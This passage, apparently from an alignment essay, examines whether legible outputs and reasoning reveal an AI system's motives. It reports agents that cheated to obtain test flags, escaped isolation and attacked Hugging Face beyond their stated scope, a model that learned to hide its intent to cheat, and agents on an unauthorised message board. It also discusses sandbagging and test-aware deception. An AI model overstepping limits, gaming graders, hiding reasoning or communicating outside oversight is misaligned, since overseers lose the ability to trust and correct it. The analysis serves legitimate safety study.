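Soundness complicates the claim that legibility concerns only what a system does, because soundness also covers wrong outputs that the system never gave but another might. Still, a perfectly sound evaluator rejects every wrong answer, whether it comes from carelessness or malice, so the system's motives don't matter to the question being checked.

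Motives matter again when the evaluator is imperfect. Suppose A and B each write 10,000 reports, of which 500 are wrong. The accountant catches 99% of A's errors, which are honest mistakes, but only 60% of B's, which are designed to escape notice. Then 5 of A's wrong reports get through, and 200 of B's. This is why OpenAI's arithmetic experiment needed sneaky provers.

Soundness also covers only the question that somebody checks. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to find a piece of text called a flag, which a program could check. Most of the agents involved already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating, so they had correct, checkable answers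 while they were attacking another company. A behavioral criterion therefore has to count everything a system does as output, including actions nobody asked for. Approving each action in advance, as in MONA, partly does this, but the overseer still judges the action and not the aim behind it.

The verdict can also change when the evaluator changes, even if the system stays the same. If the accountant retires and the successor can't follow the report, the verdict goes from "yes" to "undefined". A more skilled successor might find an error and change the verdict to "no". In either case, it would be odd to say that the system had become misaligned.

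A defender of the behavioral criterion can reply by naming the evaluator, tools and time limit in advance, much as Großmann wants people to fix the target of alignment before they see the results. That makes verdicts repeatable, but they can still change when circumstances change. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, so a careful evaluator could approve the work before the pathogen appears and refuse it afterward.

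Whether a report is legible depends on who evaluates it. That is fine for someone deciding whether to use the report, such as a new accountant, who needs to know whether they can check it themselves. It causes problems only when people treat the verdict as a permanent property of the system.

### Reading the reasoning for motives

People ask for legible answers so they can check whether the answers are right, but they often ask for legible reasoning to learn what the system is trying to do. The Hugging Face incident shows how much legible reasoning can add. Some agents kept attacking for days after they had the right flag, and someone who saw only their actions might have thought they wanted access to other computers for its own sake.

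The agents' reasoning and messages pointed to a narrower aim. Some agents had read the published paper about the test and learned that its grader also checked whether they had used the intended security flaw. They kept going because they thought the flag wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. The reasoning also showed that some agents recognised a limit and went past it. Großmann quotes one that called the attack "outside intended scope" and then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

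But reasoning text is also an output, so B could write A's reasoning as easily as A's report. Kenton and colleagues point out that language agents need incentives to explain their behaviour truthfully. The wrong incentives can make their explanations less truthful, as in the OpenAI experiment where penalising a model for incriminating reasoning taught it to hide its intention to cheat.

Even without deception, a stated reason can be incomplete. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) gave language-model agents a moral outlook and a motive, then recorded their choices in a series of encounters. One agent had the outlook "Lawful Good" and the motive "Speed". When an officer offered it power in return for helping with a corrupt scheme, it exposed the scheme and wrote that it wanted to protect innocent people. This reason fits the assigned outlook, but a reader could not tell from it that the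 agent's assigned motive was speed.

Anyone who can check a legible proof can ignore who wrote it and why, but a legible statement of motives is only as reliable as the process that produced it. The statement deserves more weight if training never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, if the model needed to write the reasoning to do the task, and if the reasoning predicts what the model does next. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning closely matched the actions and was incriminating, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to make a good impression. Friendly reasoning followed by good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because A and B would both produce it.

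Motives are also hard to judge without knowing what a system believes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An attack that would be harmless in a simulation could then reach real systems, and the attack alone wouldn't show whether the model was reckless or mistaken about where it was.

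People judge one another's motives mostly by behaviour, without reliable access to anyone's thoughts. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith thinks researchers could do this better with AI systems, since they can test a system in a huge number of situations and vary one detail at a time. But they can't safely test the situation they care about most, in which the system has a real chance to take control. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The accountant has a small version of it, because the only direct way to test what B would do with the company's payments is to put B in charge of them.

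### A system that never answers

A system that returns a blank page for every task would score perfectly on a criterion that counts only wrong answers that evaluators accept, because it gives them no answers to accept.

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) give a formula for alignment that has the same gap: for every act, if the system does it, its developers want it. They note that this is logically equivalent to the system doing nothing its developers don't want. A system that does nothing at all therefore satisfies the formula.

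The usual remedy is to require completeness as well, but a blank page still passes under the looser definition because it contains no correct answer that the verifier would have to accept. The stricter definition from Kirchner and colleagues requires a solution to every problem, which rules out blank pages but also fails every system that can't solve everything. A better remedy is to report separately the share of tasks on which the system gives a correct answer that the evaluator accepts, which is zero for the blank page. The success rate that Amit and colleagues use for self-proving models is similar.

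A score of zero shows that the system is useless, but not why. It could be unable to do the task, unwilling to risk an error, or *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. Silence can also be dangerous if people treat it as information. If an AI system monitors a dam and staff take the absence of a warning to mean that the dam is safe, then silence is an output that somebody has to be able to check.

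### A right answer that nobody can check

Suppose an AI system correctly warns that a bridge will fail within a month, but no engineer can follow its analysis. The acceptance rule rejects the warning. The system can still meet Christiano's criterion, because a system that is trying to help can know things its operator can't verify.

The best reply is that the engineers can act on the warning without believing it. If an inspection costs $50,000 and would reliably prevent a collapse costing $100 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is right exceeds 0.05%. The engineers can't check the analysis, but they can check the proposal to inspect the bridge, so the rule allows them to accept the proposal. The inspection may also make the warning itself checkable.

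This works less well when every useful response is expensive or irreversible. If the system recommended demolishing the bridge at once, or issued a new warning every day, the engineers would need a reason to trust it. A long record of accurate warnings might provide one, but B could build up such a record too. In these cases the rule still loses good answers, however the loss is described.

### Persuasion without information

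Training for legibility can also produce text that people find clear and convincing but are no better able to judge. In an invented example, evaluators see equal numbers of right and wrong solutions before and after such training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 70% | 95% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 20% | 60% |
| All solutions accepted | 45% | 77.5% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 22% | 39% |

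Großmann cites experiments in which training a model harder on an imperfect stand-in for human judgment first improved its performance on a better measure and then reduced it. Anyone who measured only approval would miss this decline and report a great success.

The new solutions aren't legible, because a legible output is one that a person can follow *and check*. But this definition doesn't help a developer who can't tell these solutions from legible ones. It would be more useful to measure both acceptance rates, using problems with known answers and wrong solutions from a model trained to deceive. This would expose the failure in the table, though only for problems with known answers.

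### A rule for relying on outputs

These objections weaken a definition of alignment much more than a rule about when to rely on an output. A blank page gives people nothing to rely on, but that doesn't make the system aligned. The bridge engineers may be right not to treat the warning as established, even if the system that issued it is aligned. And if the evaluator accepts persuasive errors, the organisation needs a better one, whatever the system's motives are.

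This narrower reading of the acceptance rule seems to be the best one. Jha and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers in general keep the ideal of alignment separate from the substitutes that people measure. The narrower reading also explains why a company can safely use B's reports if the accountant checks each one and B can do nothing else.

The drawback is that the company can't use the rule to decide how much access B should have. A year of checked reports justifies relying on those reports, and perhaps on similar ones, but it doesn't justify giving B control of payments that nobody will check. To make that decision, the company has to predict how B will behave in situations where it hasn't been tested, which makes B's motives relevant again.

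### Evidence that convinces people

Anyone who found evidence of bad motives would have to convince others to act on it. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from inside a model would rarely be enough. Suppose a tool that reads the model's internal state predicts that an action will have terrible consequences and that this is no accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade a company to withdraw a valuable system, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support. He thinks evidence will prompt a costly response only if it rests at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

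On this argument, such tools still have several uses. They could help researchers find a situation in which the model does something plainly harmful, or support one interpretation of a harmful act over another. Developers could use them to test ways of removing misalignment. Greenblatt accepts that internal reasoning might convince people if it looked malign and also predicted the model's behaviour. Methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim in front of a human judge, could help people understand more. Beyond the limit of what people can understand with such help, he writes, a misaligned system could do harm without leaving any legible evidence.

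Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects more from looking inside models. He wrote in an April 2025 essay that their opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking and to rally support, because nobody can "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. One participant in the discussion of *To be legible* suggested that researchers could use what they find inside a model to predict a harmful act and then demonstrate it, which would narrow the gap between the two views.

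Other readers objected that Greenblatt had offered little evidence about what persuades people. One commenter on *To be legible* compared internal signals to EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which doctors sometimes act on before a patient has any symptoms. Doctors can do this because they have seen how often such patterns precede illness. An alarm for deception would need a similar record, because without known cases of deception nobody could calculate how often the alarm is right. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly goes off in 1% of honest ones. If 100 conversations in 100,000 are deceptive, it will go off 1,089 times, and only 90 of those alarms, about 8%, will be correct.

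The events of 2026 support part of Greenblatt's argument. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It made these sacrifices in response to an act that anyone could understand. But behaviour isn't automatically legible either. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July still didn't know about the board or what the communication meant.

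Staged tests probably persuade fewer people than real incidents. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that misbehaviour under threats of shutdown or conflicting instructions doesn't show that a released model has malicious objectives. According to another participant in the discussion, Greenblatt mainly means a really dangerous action, not a model's description of what it would do.

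If Greenblatt is right, people will reject an accusation they can't check, much as they would reject any other uncheckable output under the acceptance rule. But rejecting an accusation leaves a suspect system in use. A cautious organisation could reverse this by requiring checkable evidence that a system is safe before giving it more access. An unexplained alarm could then be enough to delay the decision, though many alarms would be false. It is harder to say what evidence would be enough to end the delay, because by Santos-Grueiro's result, no finite set of behavioral tests can rule out a system like B if it can tell when somebody is testing it.
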